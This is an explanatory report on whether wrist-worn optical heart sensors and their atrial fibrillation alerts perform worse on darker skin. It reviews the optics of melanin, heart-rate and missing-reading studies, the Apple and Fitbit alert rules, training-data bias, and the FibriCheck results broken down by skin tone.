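A detector that uses only the tachogram has far less information from which to infer skin tone or race, because the time between beats doesn't depend on the signal's brightness. But the premature beats that Christensen and colleagues counted appear in a tachogram as irregularity, and their frequency differs between Black and white people. A developer could test for such inference directly by training a second model to guess skin tone or race from the same input. If that model does no better than chance, the input gives the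 detector no way to infer them. If it does better, the developer can compare how often the detector flags light-skinned and dark-skinned people whose simultaneous ECGs show the same rhythm.

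## How skin tone changes the light signal

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs green light, so a watch gets less light back from darker skin. Whether this causes errors depends on how much noise the sensor picks up and on what the software has to work out. Most of the evidence concerns heart rate, not AF. At rest, watches measure heart rate about equally well on all skin tones. During exercise, some studies find larger errors or more missing readings on dark skin, but few of these studies included more than ten people with the darkest skin.

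### The path of the light

The epidermis, the outer layer of skin, is roughly a tenth of a millimetre thick and contains melanin but no blood. The sensor detects blood filling the small vessels in the dermis, the layer below. Light from the watch crosses the epidermis, scatters in the dermis and crosses the epidermis again before it reaches the detector.

The watch uses green light with a wavelength near 530 nanometres. Green light gives more accurate heart rates than red light when the wearer moves, but melanin absorbs more of it, according to *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*. *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring* puts the absorption of epidermal melanin at 100 to 1,000 times that of the dermis.

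People of all skin tones have about the same number of melanin-producing cells (Setchfield, Gorman and colleagues, 2024, *Effect of skin color on optical properties*). In darker skin, these cells make more melanosomes, the particles that hold melanin, and pass more of them to the surrounding cells. The particles are about twice as large as in lighter skin and lie singly instead of in clumps. Melanosomes both absorb and scatter light.

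Setchfield and colleagues pooled published measurements and found that dark skin absorbed 6% to 74% more light than light skin, depending on the wavelength. Only three teams had measured the darkest skin, in 12 people altogether, and one of them could not measure it between 500 and 600 nanometres because the skin absorbed too much light for their method. The pooled figures for the darkest skin at a watch's green wavelength therefore come from a few newborn babies and one adult. The differences between dark and light skin shrink at longer wavelengths, and in one of the studies they had disappeared by 850 nanometres, in the infrared.

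### Signal and noise

The light that reaches the detector has a large steady part, which comes back from tissue that does not change, and a small pulsing part, which varies with each heartbeat. Engineers call the pulsing part divided by the steady part the AC/DC ratio. A simple formula shows what melanin does to each:

detected light = L × exp(−2μd) × (S + P)

L is the brightness of the watch's light, μ is how strongly the epidermis absorbs it per millimetre, and d is the thickness of the epidermis. The factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the epidermis twice. S and P are the steady and pulsing shares of the light that the dermis sends back. In an invented example, L × S is 1,000 units, L × P is 10, the epidermis is 0.1 mm thick, and μ is 1 in light skin and 5 in dark skin.

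| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Light surviving both crossings | 82% | 37% |
| Steady part | 819 | 368 |
| Pulsing part | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| AC/DC ratio | 1% | 1% |
| Noise from the electronics | 1 | 1 |
| Pulsing part ÷ noise | 8.2 | 3.7 |

Melanin reduces the steady and pulsing parts of the signal by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But electronic noise arises inside the watch, so in this example it stays at 1 while the pulse shrinks. Noise from the random arrival of light particles falls only with the square root of the light. The pulse is therefore harder to pick out on dark skin. In this example, a light 2.2 times as bright would make up the difference but shorten battery life. Apple and Garmin watches brighten their lights when the signal is weak, according to *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* (2025).

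A brighter light does not fully solve the problem, because some light reflects off the skin's surface to the detector without passing through melanin or reaching blood. Suppose this surface light adds 100 units to the steady part of the signal on both wrists. The AC/DC ratio is then 0.89% on light skin and 0.79% on dark skin, or about 12% lower. If wrist movement changes the surface light by 5%, the disturbance is 5 units, which is smaller than the pulse on light skin but larger than the pulse on dark skin. A brighter light increases both the disturbance and the pulse. This may be why differences between skin tones, where researchers find them, tend to appear during exercise.

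More detailed computer models give similar results. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, describe simulations in which the AC/DC ratio fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin, and by more than 60% between people of normal weight and people with severe obesity, whose skin is thicker and vessels lie deeper. If the models are right, body mass weakens the signal much more than skin tone does.

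*Development of a dynamic pulsatile phantom for the photoplethysmographic waveform* describes artificial skin with a pulsing vessel inside. The AC/DC ratio fell with darker skin and with deeper vessels. The lightest skin over a vessel 5 mm deep gave about the same ratio as the darkest skin over one 3.75 mm deep. The artificial vessel represented an artery, which lies deeper than the small vessels a watch mostly reads, so these exact depths do not apply to watches.

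### Why pulse oximeters fail differently

Pulse oximeters and smartwatches both use PPG, but they take different information from the light, so they go wrong in different ways. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the fingertip, estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Its well-known tendency to read too high in dark-skinned patients therefore doesn't show that smartwatches must be biased too, though people often cite it as evidence.

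An oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less red and more infrared light than blood that does not. The device calculates the AC/DC ratio for each colour and divides the red ratio by the infrared ratio. It converts the result, R, into an oxygen level using a curve the manufacturer fitted to measurements on volunteers. A common approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.8 gives an oxygen level of 90%.

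Melanin can lower R, although it cancels out of both AC/DC ratios in the simple formula above. Stray light adds to the steady part of the signal and does not cancel, and because melanin absorbs red light more strongly than infrared, the red ratio falls further. If that lowers R from 0.8 to 0.72, the oximeter shows 92% for a patient whose true level is 90%, even if the signal is clean. The fitted curve can also introduce errors if the volunteers' skin differed from the patient's.

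*Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* (Singh, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) pooled 23 studies, with 59,684 people in total, that compared oximeter readings with blood samples. On average, the oximeters read 1.27 percentage points too high in people with dark skin (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.95) and 0.70 points too high in people with light skin (0.17 to 1.22). The gap was statistically significant, but Singh and colleagues judged the bias too small to matter clinically because it was under 4 points.

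That judgement is open to question. Doctors give oxygen and some drugs only below certain cut-offs, so even a small shift in readings puts some patients on the wrong side. Errors in individual patients were also much larger than the average, up to about 9 points too high on dark skin. Singh and colleagues themselves cite hospital studies in which low oxygen went undetected more often in darker-skinned patients, who were also treated later. The evidence on cause is also incomplete, because 13 of the 23 studies sorted patients by race and only four by skin tone.

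Rhythm detection needs only the time of each beat. If melanin shrinks the whole pulse wave to 40% of its height, every peak still occurs at the same moment. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, make this argument for heart rate, which watches find from the wave's shape rather than its height. Errors arise when noise hides a peak or creates a false one. At 75 beats per minute the beats are 0.8 seconds apart, so a missed beat leaves a gap of 1.6 seconds and a false peak splits one interval into two shorter ones. The software may then classify a regular rhythm as irregular, or discard that part of the recording as too noisy and miss real AF.

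An oximeter's bias on dark skin therefore does not prove that a watch misses AF on dark skin, and a watch that times beats well may still give poor oxygen readings. A device can correct a consistent shift in its readings if it has data on the wearer's skin tone. Mulholland and colleagues cite a study in which such a correction improved oxygen readings from a wrist device. But skin tone data does not help recover a beat that the sensor never picked up.

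### How researchers measure skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale is the most common measure of skin tone in these studies. The American dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for skin diseases. It has six types, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. It classifies skin by its reaction to the sun, so it measures colour only indirectly. Setchfield and colleagues call it unreliable for darker skin, although dermatologists still treat it as the standard.

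Studies also assign skin types in different ways. In *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types*, participants filled in a ten-item questionnaire that included eye colour. In *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025), two researchers rated each person and a third settled disagreements. The same person may therefore be classified as type V in one study and type IV in another.

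The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades. A rater picks the one closest to the person's skin. The scale describes colour directly and distinguishes more dark shades than the Fitzpatrick scale, but the result still depends on the lighting, the screen or print, and the rater. Mulholland and colleagues cite research on older scales in which clinicians struggled to tell neighbouring categories apart and the same rater gave different ratings on different occasions.

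A colorimeter avoids the rater. It shines a standard light on the skin and measures its lightness, L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and its yellowness, b*. Researchers combine the two into the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 17 has an ITA of 41° and is classified as light. Skin with an L* of 35 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of −45° and is classified as dark. ITA correlates closely with the melanin content of the epidermis (R² = 0.96, according to Mulholland and colleagues).

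Colorimeter readings depend heavily on where the researcher measures. The people in the study by Mulholland and colleagues had an average ITA of 31° on the inner upper arm and 12° where the devices sat, so a reading from the inner arm would have made the skin under the devices seem much lighter than it was. Pressing the probe too hard also makes skin look paler by pushing blood out of it. Studies use different ITA cutoffs for dark skin. Mulholland and colleagues used 10°, while an oximeter study they cite used −30°. A colorimeter can cost more than $20,000, which helps explain why few studies of watches have used one.

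Some researchers have no measure of skin tone and use race instead. Singh and colleagues converted race, ethnicity and skin tone into a single scale of light, medium and dark to pool the studies. They acknowledge that this puts most white Americans in the light group, although many have medium skin.

### Errors in heart rate

Researchers usually test a watch's heart rate against an ECG patch or a chest strap, which also records the heart's electrical signal. Early results conflicted. In *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, Bent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) tested six devices on 53 people spread evenly across the Fitzpatrick types. Skin tone had no significant overall effect on the error, while physical activity raised it by about 30%. The effect of skin tone varied between devices, mainly because of one research-grade sensor.

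A later review by Koerber and colleagues covered 10 studies and 469 people. According to Hung and colleagues, four of the studies found lower accuracy on darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results. But other researchers have cited the review as showing that smartwatches are significantly less accurate on dark skin. *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*, a survey of the field, calls the reports contradictory.

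Singh and colleagues pooled four studies of wearable devices with 176 people. On average, the devices read 0.6 beats per minute too low on dark skin and 1.2 too low on light skin, and neither error differed significantly from zero. These averages can hide large errors, because a reading 30 beats too high cancels one 30 beats too low. About 95% of errors should fall between −34 and +33 beats per minute on dark skin, and between −16 and +14 on light skin.

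The errors look twice as widely scattered on dark skin as on light skin, but the comparison is weak. Only 16 people in the pool had dark skin, all from the experiment by Bent and colleagues, so the meta-analysis adds no new dark-skinned participants. About half of the light-skinned people came from other studies, nearly all from one that tested only the Apple Watch, the most accurate device in Bent and colleagues' tests. The wider scatter on dark skin may therefore partly reflect less accurate devices.

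Hung and colleagues found the clearest difference, in a study of 25 young adults who rode a recumbent exercise bike while wearing a Fitbit Charge 5. The table shows the average size of the error in beats per minute, regardless of whether the watch read too high or too low.

| | Light skin (types I–II) | Medium skin (types III–IV) | Dark skin (types V–VI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting at rest | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
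| Low intensity | 4.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Moderate intensity | 4.8 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| High intensity | 3.5 | 14.9 | 16.5 |

The high-intensity figure for dark skin comes from 26 readings in at most nine people. The standard deviation was 26.5, larger than the average, so a few very large errors probably account for much of that average. The groups also differed in sex and body mass index (BMI), and the analysis did not adjust for either. All eight light-skinned participants were women, compared with three of the nine dark-skinned participants, and the dark-skinned group had a higher average BMI (25.5 against 22.4).

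Other studies from 2025 found less evidence of an effect. *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* tested the Garmin Forerunner 45 on 29 people who walked or jogged on an outdoor track. The watch read about 11 beats per minute too low when people first sped up, with no significant difference between skin types. However, only seven people were in the darkest group, and the two people with the most extreme errors were both among them. If skin tone made no difference, both would be in that group about one time in 20. This is suggestive, but the pattern was noticed after the fact.

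Some null results provide no evidence about dark skin. *Reliability and Accuracy of the Fitbit Charge 4 Photoplethysmography Heart Rate Sensor* reports no influence of skin tone, but its participants' skin ranged only from type II to type IV.

### Missing readings

When the signal is poor, a watch can report a bad estimate or nothing. Leaving the missing readings out of an analysis can hide a difference between groups, as can leaving out ECGs that the software cannot classify.

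Mulholland and colleagues used a colorimeter to measure the skin color of 28 healthy adults, ten of whom had dark skin. The participants cycled for 40 minutes wearing an Apple Watch Series 8, a Garmin vivosmart 5 and a SlateSafety armband, which companies use to monitor workers. Skin tone did not predict the size of the heart-rate error for the Apple or Garmin watch, and the darkest skin added only about one beat per minute to the armband's error.

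The missing readings show a different pattern for the armband. The study reports what share of the unexplained missing readings came from dark-skinned participants, which is enough to roughly calculate how often each group's readings went missing.

| | Unexplained missing readings, dark skin | Unexplained missing readings, other participants | Share of outliers from the ten dark-skinned participants |
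|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | about 3% | about 2% | 61% |
| Garmin vivosmart 5 | about 2% | about 2% | 56% |
| SlateSafety armband | about 48% | about 5% | 62% |

The armband lost nearly half the readings from dark-skinned wearers, while the two watches lost few readings in either group. Readings with extreme errors made up 1% to 3% of the data. Dark-skinned participants were 36% of the sample but produced more than half of these outliers on every device. Mulholland and colleagues removed the outliers before testing whether skin tone affected accuracy, so their finding of little or no effect applies only to the remaining readings.

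Each person contributed many readings, so two or three people with a badly fitting band could produce much of this pattern. Bent and colleagues also found no significant difference in missing readings between skin tones in the four consumer devices they tested. The armband result shows that a large loss on dark skin is possible, but nobody has shown it for a current smartwatch. Such a loss would matter for AF because a watch cannot detect an episode while it records nothing usable.

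### Skin tone and body mass

The optical models predict that obesity weakens the signal more than dark skin does, so researchers can mistake one effect for the other if their darker-skinned participants are also heavier. To separate the two effects, Kostrna and colleagues recruited 58 Hispanic adults with skin of types III to V, 25 of whom had a BMI of 30 or more. Each person cycled on a recumbent bike while wearing watches from Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Garmin.

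The average error was 4.5% of the heart rate in people with type V skin (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.5), compared with 2.9% for type III and 2.7% for type IV. At 150 beats per minute, the error would be about seven beats per minute for type V and four for the other two types. After adjustment for BMI, the type V error was still about 1.6 percentage points higher, though this was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). Only four people had type V skin, and Kostrna and colleagues describe the result as provisional.

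BMI did not significantly change the size of the watches' error, but it changed the direction. A table in the preprint of the study, *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations* (2026), shows that in each of the three skin types the watches read one to two beats per minute higher in people with a BMI over 30 than in people with a BMI under 25. The preprint's abstract also included the claim that higher BMI increased the percentage error. The study's test did not support that claim, and the published abstract omits it.

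In these volunteers, skin tone and obesity both had smaller effects than the optical models might suggest. One likely reason is that watches can compensate for a weak signal with brighter light and filtering, at least when the wrist is still. All participants held the handles of a stationary bike, so the study did not test free arm movement in people with dark skin, obesity or both.

### From heart rate to heart rhythm

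The small numbers of dark-skinned participants are typical. Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues (2026), in *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, reviewed 186 studies that tested consumer PPG devices and found that only 35 reported Fitzpatrick type. Of these, 19 gave enough detail to estimate the number of participants with each type. The median number with type V was zero, as was the median number with type VI. The share of studies reporting Fitzpatrick type rose from 4% in 2019 to 38% in the part of 2025 that the review covers. Larger datasets do not necessarily help. The American All of Us research programme collects Fitbit data from its volunteers, but it did not record their skin colour when *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* was published.

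Even a large study of heart rate would only partly answer the question about AF, because heart rate is an average over many beats. If a watch misses one beat in 30 seconds at a steady 75 beats per minute, the average falls by about two beats per minute, which would pass any of the usual accuracy standards. But in the tachogram, the missed beat produces one interval twice as long as its neighbours. A watch can therefore measure heart rate well on dark skin and still produce a tachogram with too many errors to judge the rhythm.

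Heart rate variability, which measures how much the intervals between beats vary, is closer to what AF detection needs. Bent and colleagues tested it and found no difference in accuracy between skin tones. *Reliability and Accuracy of the Fitbit Charge 4 Photoplethysmography Heart Rate Sensor* cites another study that found no effect of skin tone on the quality of beat-to-beat intervals. But Mulholland and colleagues list a 2020 study of beat-to-beat monitoring at the wrist among those that found worse performance on darker skin. Few other studies can help resolve the disagreement. Schipper and colleagues found 160 studies that tested pulse rate but only 19 that tested heart rate variability, three of which reported the participants' skin type.

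## How a pulse signal becomes an alert

A smartwatch's software warns the wearer of AF only after a series of irregular readings, which prevents most false alarms. The sensor therefore has to pick up a usable signal several times during one episode of AF. If dark skin makes even a few more readings unusable, the gap in alerts between dark-skinned and light-skinned wearers could be much larger than the gap in usable readings, mainly for short episodes.

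### From pulse to irregularity score

The software filters out noise, finds the peak of each pulse wave and lists the times between peaks as a tachogram. It also discards unreliable data. Fitbit's software uses the device's motion sensor to analyse only periods when the wearer is still (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022, *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*). The Apple Watch also takes a tachogram only if the wearer is still enough (Apple white paper, 2020).

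Apple's *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature Instructions for Use* lists movement, dark wrist tattoos and cold among the factors that can interfere with a reading. It doesn't list dark skin, although dark skin also weakens the signal. According to the white paper, the watch compensates for skin tone by brightening its light, adjusting the sensitivity of its detector and changing how often it samples the signal.

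The software then scores how irregular the tachogram is. Companies keep their formulas secret, but a simple score, the average change from one interval to the next, shows the principle. Intervals of 0.80, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.81 seconds score about 0.02, and the AF-like intervals 0.62, 0.95, 0.71, 1.10 and 0.58 score 0.37. At a steady 75 beats per minute, one missed beat raises a one-minute score from 0.02 to only about 0.04, but ten raise it to about 0.27, which starts to look like AF. Occasional errors in beat detection are therefore harmless, but a poor signal can make a regular heartbeat seem irregular.

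Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) note in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* that premature beats also make a tachogram irregular but often follow a repeating pattern that software can recognise. Artefacts, the disturbances caused by movement or poor contact, vary much more and are harder to remove.

### The Apple and Fitbit rules

One irregular tachogram is weak evidence of AF. In part of the Apple Heart Study, a single one coincided with AF on an ECG patch 66.6% of the time, compared with 79% for a full alert, according to Medthority's *On the pulse*. If a watch took 12 tachograms a day, wrongly scored 1% of them as irregular, and sent an alert for each of those, a healthy wearer would get about 44 false alarms a year. Requiring repeated irregular tachograms before an alert removes nearly all of these if the errors are random,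 but not if the wearer has frequent premature beats that cause the same error every time.

Apple and Fitbit published different rules for combining tachograms.

| | Apple | Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each tachogram | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| How often | Every 2 to 4 hours, then at least 15 minutes apart after an irregular one | Every 2.5 minutes while the wearer is still, so each overlaps the next by half |
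| Needed for an alert | 5 of 6 in a row irregular, within 48 hours | 11 in a row irregular |
| Effect of a regular tachogram | The second one resets the count | The first one resets the count |
| Shortest AF episode that can trigger an alert | About 1 hour | 30 minutes |

Fitbit's 30 minutes is the first five-minute window plus ten steps of 2.5 minutes. Apple's rule requires five irregular tachograms, and the four gaps between them take at least an hour. An alert also depends on when the first check happens. If the watch checks every two hours, a single two-hour episode has at most a 50% chance of setting off an alert, because the first check must fall in its first hour. A three-hour episode is long enough regardless of when the checks fall, if the wearer keeps still when needed.

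In October 2021 the FDA cleared version 2 of Apple's software, which uses a neural network to classify each tachogram, according to a clearance summary that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces. In July 2023 the FDA also allowed Apple to change how many irregular tachograms trigger an alert, and over what period, without a new application. Under the clearance document, also on Innolitics, the new rule must have a PPV equivalent to that of version 2, and the test data must include minimum numbers by age, sex, race and skin tone, based on the US population.

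Apple has to announce any such change in its instructions for use. The July 2023 instructions mention only that the software confirms an irregular rhythm on "multiple readings", without giving a number. *Leveraging Apple Watch for Cardiovascular Care*, an Apple-funded guide for clinicians by O'Quinn, Desai and colleagues, still describes checks every two hours, the 48-hour period and the reset after two regular tachograms. Apple has therefore probably kept the rule, although its current instructions don't confirm it.

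The Apple Watch Series 12 measures heart rate every five seconds, according to Apple (2026). Readings this frequent could support a rule that catches shorter AF episodes, but MacRumors' *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign* (2026) does not list AF alerts among the features that need the new sensors.

The FDA cleared Fitbit's software in April 2022 based on the study by Lubitz and colleagues, so the published rule applies at least to that version. According to the clearance summary on Innolitics, the software classifies each tachogram as signs of AF, no signs of AF or unanalysable, and sends at most one alert in 24 hours.

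### How lost readings become missed AF

A toy model of the Fitbit rule shows how strongly unanalysable tachograms can affect alerts. Suppose the wearer is in AF throughout, the software recognises AF in every readable window, a single unreadable window breaks the run, and each window is readable or not independently of the others. The chance that all 11 windows are readable is then the chance for one window raised to the power of 11. Longer episodes contain more windows, so a later run can succeed after an earlier one fails.

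| Share of windows readable | 30-minute episode (11 windows) | 1-hour episode (23 windows) | 2-hour episode (47 windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 57% | 89% | over 99% |
| 90% | 31% | 68% | 94% |
| 80% | 9% | 29% | 58% |

If a watch could read 99% of windows on light skin and 95% on dark skin, it would detect 90% of half-hour episodes on light skin and 57% on dark skin. For two-hour episodes, the rates would be almost equal. The medical case for treatment is also weakest for short episodes, so this kind of gap would probably do less harm than one would expect from the half-hour figures.

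The model's main weakness is its assumption that windows fail independently. Neighbouring windows share half their data, and a loose strap can make an hour of data unreadable. If the same 10% loss comes as one 48-minute gap in an eight-hour night, a half-hour episode at a random time has a better than 80% chance of avoiding it, compared with 31% under the model. Fitbit's software may also tolerate an unreadable window within a run. But if the sensor fails for most of the night on some wearers, as the armband tested by Mulholland and colleagues might, the watch will miss long episodes too.

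In the study by Lubitz and colleagues, participants wore a Fitbit for a median of 23 hours a day, but those also wearing an ECG patch had usable tachograms for a median of only eight hours, mostly during sleep. Of the 340 people whose patch showed AF, 22% had it only while awake, and the software flagged 68%. The longest episode lasted a median of 11 hours in people it flagged, compared with seven hours in everyone with AF. This fits the model's prediction that watches miss short episodes, but the study doesn't show whether the amount of usable data differed by skin tone.

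### Detectors that read the raw signal

A tachogram keeps only the timing of the beats. A deep-learning detector can instead take the light signal as input and output a rhythm class such as AF or normal, with no separate step for finding beats. It learns which features of the wave matter from thousands of ECG-labelled recordings. Apple's detector appears to combine the two approaches by applying a neural network to beat timing, because the FDA documents describe its input as pulse rate data and its task as classifying tachograms.

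The two kinds of detector fail differently when the signal is disturbed. Sološenko and colleagues trained one of each on wrist recordings from 34 heart patients, 15 of them with AF. They tested both on 260,000 simulated 25-second signals, most of which contained an artefact of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. The table shows sensitivity, then specificity, for signals with 12-second artefacts.

| Artefact | Raw-signal network | Detector based on beat intervals |
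|---|---|---|
| None | 92% / 86% | 94% / 94% |
| Poor contact | 85% / 84% | 81% / 73% |
| Hand movement | 76% / 84% | 80% / 79% |
| Forearm movement | 67% / 83% | 75% / 83% |
| Sensor shifting on the skin | 40% / 83% | 63% / 87% |

The raw-signal network mostly missed AF and produced few extra false alarms, while the interval-based detector both missed AF and produced extra false alarms. A commercial watch would discard many of these signals before classifying them, so the figures overstate the errors to expect in practice. The pulse signal is smaller on dark skin, so the same wrist movement is larger relative to it and the losses would probably be greater. The simulations did not vary skin tone, so how much greater is unknown.

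Sološenko and colleagues also let the detectors give no answer when the result was uncertain. This removed 36% to 64% of the interval-based detector's false alarms, depending on the artefact, but with a 12-second artefact it left 26% to 34% of signals without a clear answer.

### Training data

The make-up of a network's training recordings can create a gap in accuracy between skin tones that the sensor alone would not. Developers usually train a network to reduce the total number of errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training recordings come from people with dark skin and the rest from people with light skin. A change to the network that corrects errors on 1% of the light-skin recordings and causes errors on 10% of the dark-skin ones removes 9.5 errors and adds 5, so training will favour it. Similarly, a network that checks signal quality may reject usable recordings from dark skin as noise if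 it was trained on few of them.

The mix of cases in the training data matters too, because a network that can infer skin tone may learn to flag dark-skinned people less often. This could happen if the AF recordings came from a clinic with mostly light-skinned patients and the normal recordings from a more varied group of volunteers. There is some evidence that a network can infer skin tone from the light signal. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes several models trained to predict Fitzpatrick type from the light signals of 823 people, and reports a clear dependence on skin tone. However, it counts predictions within one type of the true type as correct. Always guessing type III would then be correct for everyone with types II to IV, so the result doesn't show how precisely a network can infer skin tone.

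Apple trained version 2 on data from more than 2,500 people and over 3 million pulse recordings. The FDA summary gives their race as 71.5% White, 18.0% Black and 10.5% other. The share of Black people was larger than in the US population, so simple under-representation by race is less likely. The summary also mentions a broad range of skin tones but gives no numbers, and the figures for race can't replace them. Apple matched the mix of rhythms and demographics across its training and test sets, which keeps the sets comparable but doesn't guarantee that AF was equally common in each racial group within them.

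Developers must also choose the score above which a tachogram counts as AF. Apple set this threshold using pooled data. A single threshold can give different sensitivity in two groups if one group's signals are noisier, even when the network was trained on plenty of data from both.

### Unreadable recordings

Researchers often calculate accuracy only from the recordings that the software could classify, which can exclude many recordings. In *Accuracy of a Standalone Atrial Fibrillation Detection Algorithm*, Selder, Te Kolste and colleagues (2023) tested FibriCheck, a commercial detector, on Fitbit watches worn by 73 patients before and after a procedure to restore normal rhythm. FibriCheck checks the quality of each one-minute recording before it analyzes the rhythm, and it rejected 182 of 719 recordings (25%).

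Sensitivity was 95% when rejected recordings were excluded, but 71% when those made during AF were counted as misses. On a second device, a Biostrap wristband, the software rejected 31% of recordings, and the corresponding sensitivities were 96% and 67%. The lower figures are a worst case, since a watch can try again a minute later. When Selder and colleagues put the Fitbit recordings in groups of about five and took the majority result, the software failed to classify only 5% of the groups, and sensitivity was at least 93%.

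Leaving unreadable recordings out of the analysis can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose two groups each have 100 recordings made during AF. The software rejects 10 as unreadable in the first group and 40 in the second, and recognises AF in 95% of the rest in each group. A study that drops the rejected recordings will report 95% sensitivity in both groups. If every recording is counted, sensitivity is about 86% in the first group and 57% in the second. A study can avoid this problem by reporting the share of unreadable recordings in each group alongside the accuracy on the readable ones.

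Selder and colleagues looked for patient characteristics that predicted rejected recordings, but skin tone and race were not among them. Patients with narrowed arteries in the limbs had about ten times the odds of a rejected recording, though only three of the Fitbit wearers had the condition. Weight made no significant difference.

Apple's main test of version 2 leaves a similar question open. Of the 573 participants, 141 either did not finish the study or contributed only to secondary analyses, and Apple's instructions do not separate the two groups or give their race. Sensitivity was 88.6% in the remaining participants with AF. Only 57 of the 573 were Black, so a breakdown of sensitivity by race would have included perhaps 15 Black participants with AF.

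### What a single-lead ECG avoids

A watch ECG has one lead, meaning one electrical view of the heart. It measures the heartbeat directly, so it doesn't depend on light passing through melanin or on a pulse wave that may be weak at the wrist. Software still has to classify the recording, and sometimes it can't.

Apple attributes most unreadable ECGs to movement, sweat and a weak signal. Weak signals are more common in thin people, whose hearts can sit at an angle that lowers the voltage between the arms. Apple's early figure of 98.3% sensitivity for AF excludes the 12.2% of recordings that could not be classified, according to an archived Apple product page. Papalamprakopoulou and colleagues point out that most studies of watch ECGs leave out inconclusive recordings. In one study they review, the share of inconclusive recordings fell from 14% to 4.1% when a cardiologist read the tracings.

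Few tests of these algorithms across racial groups have been published. In its white paper, Apple describes testing the ECG sensor and software on about 2,500 people of "various ethnicities", but it reports no results by group for those tests. It says unreadable recordings were the main source of variation, without linking them to ethnicity.

Race could still affect the results indirectly. In Apple's tests, the ECG software could not classify 19.8% of recordings from people with frequent premature atrial beats, and it labelled 23.5% of the rest as AF. These beats are more common in white than in Black Americans, so the software could give white wearers more false AF results even if the device records everyone's ECG equally well.

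## Measured accuracy for atrial fibrillation by skin tone and race

Two published studies give separate sensitivity figures for dark-skinned or Black people, and in both, the device missed more AF in that group. In one, phone software recognised AF in 80% of recordings from people with dark skin and 98% of recordings from people with pale skin. In the other, a prescription watch detected 68% of AF intervals in Black participants and 97% in white participants. The first gap is based on about five dark-skinned people with AF, and a few people could also account for the second. Apple tested more people and reported no difference, but gave no figures by group. A study would need about 210 people with AF in each group to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points.

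### How few studies report results by group

In a 2026 conference abstract published in *Circulation*, Li, Luo and Zhang measured the shortage of evidence. They searched six databases for articles on PPG and cardiovascular disease from January 2015 to May 2024, screened 4,981 and kept 635. Only 68 of these mentioned technical problems with darker skin, such as light absorption by melanin, and 40 mentioned that too few dark-skinned people take part in studies. Four discussed the weaknesses of skin-tone measures such as the Fitzpatrick scale.

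Of the 130 clinical studies of AF detection among the 635 articles, two reported results by group. Li and colleagues give both sets of results by race, not skin tone. The large Fitbit study by Lubitz and colleagues gives the diagnostic yield of alerts by race but not sensitivity, so it doesn't show how much AF the watch missed. The other study, a test of the Verily Study Watch, does give sensitivity.

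Some studies could not compare accuracy between groups. *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography* tested a device that combines PPG with an ECG, and every participant was white. The researchers name this as a limitation and note that results might differ for other skin colours.

### The FibriCheck study

The clearest comparison by skin tone was published after that search ended. *Fibricheck detection capabilities for atrial fibrillation (FDA–AF)* (Sollee, Cheema and colleagues, 2025) tested FibriCheck as a phone app. The user covers the phone's camera with a fingertip for one minute, and the app extracts a pulse signal from the colour changes in the video. One neural network then rejects recordings that are too noisy, a second finds the heartbeats and a third classifies the rhythm as regular, possible AF or unclassified.

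The study recruited cardiology patients at three American and two Belgian hospitals. Each of the 236 participants in the analysis made a recording on ten phones in turn, eight iPhones and two Samsungs, with up to three attempts per phone if the quality was too low. Two 12-lead ECGs, taken during the third and eighth recordings, gave the true rhythm, which was AF in 60 participants. Sollee and colleagues excluded recordings from ten people with atrial flutter and 48 recordings of insufficient quality, and analysed the remaining 2,195.

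Overall sensitivity was 96.3% and specificity was 99.3%. The table gives the results by skin tone. The paper reports percentages, not counts, so the numbers of recordings and of people with AF are calculated from the percentages and their confidence intervals. The calculated misses total 21 of 573 recordings, which matches the overall sensitivity.

| | Pale (types I–II) | Medium (types III–IV) | Dark (types V–VI) |
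|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 160 | 44 | 32 |
| People with AF (estimate) | 48 | 7 | 5 |
| Recordings made during AF | 456 | 68 | 49 |
| Missed by the software | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Sensitivity, software alone | 97.6% | 100% | 79.6% |
| 95% confidence interval, software alone | 95.7% to 98.8% | 94.7% to 100% | 65.7% to 89.8% |
| Sensitivity after technician review | 99.3% | 100% | 93.8% |
| 95% confidence interval after review | 98.1% to 99.9% | 94.7% to 100% | 82.8% to 98.7% |
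| Specificity, software alone | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

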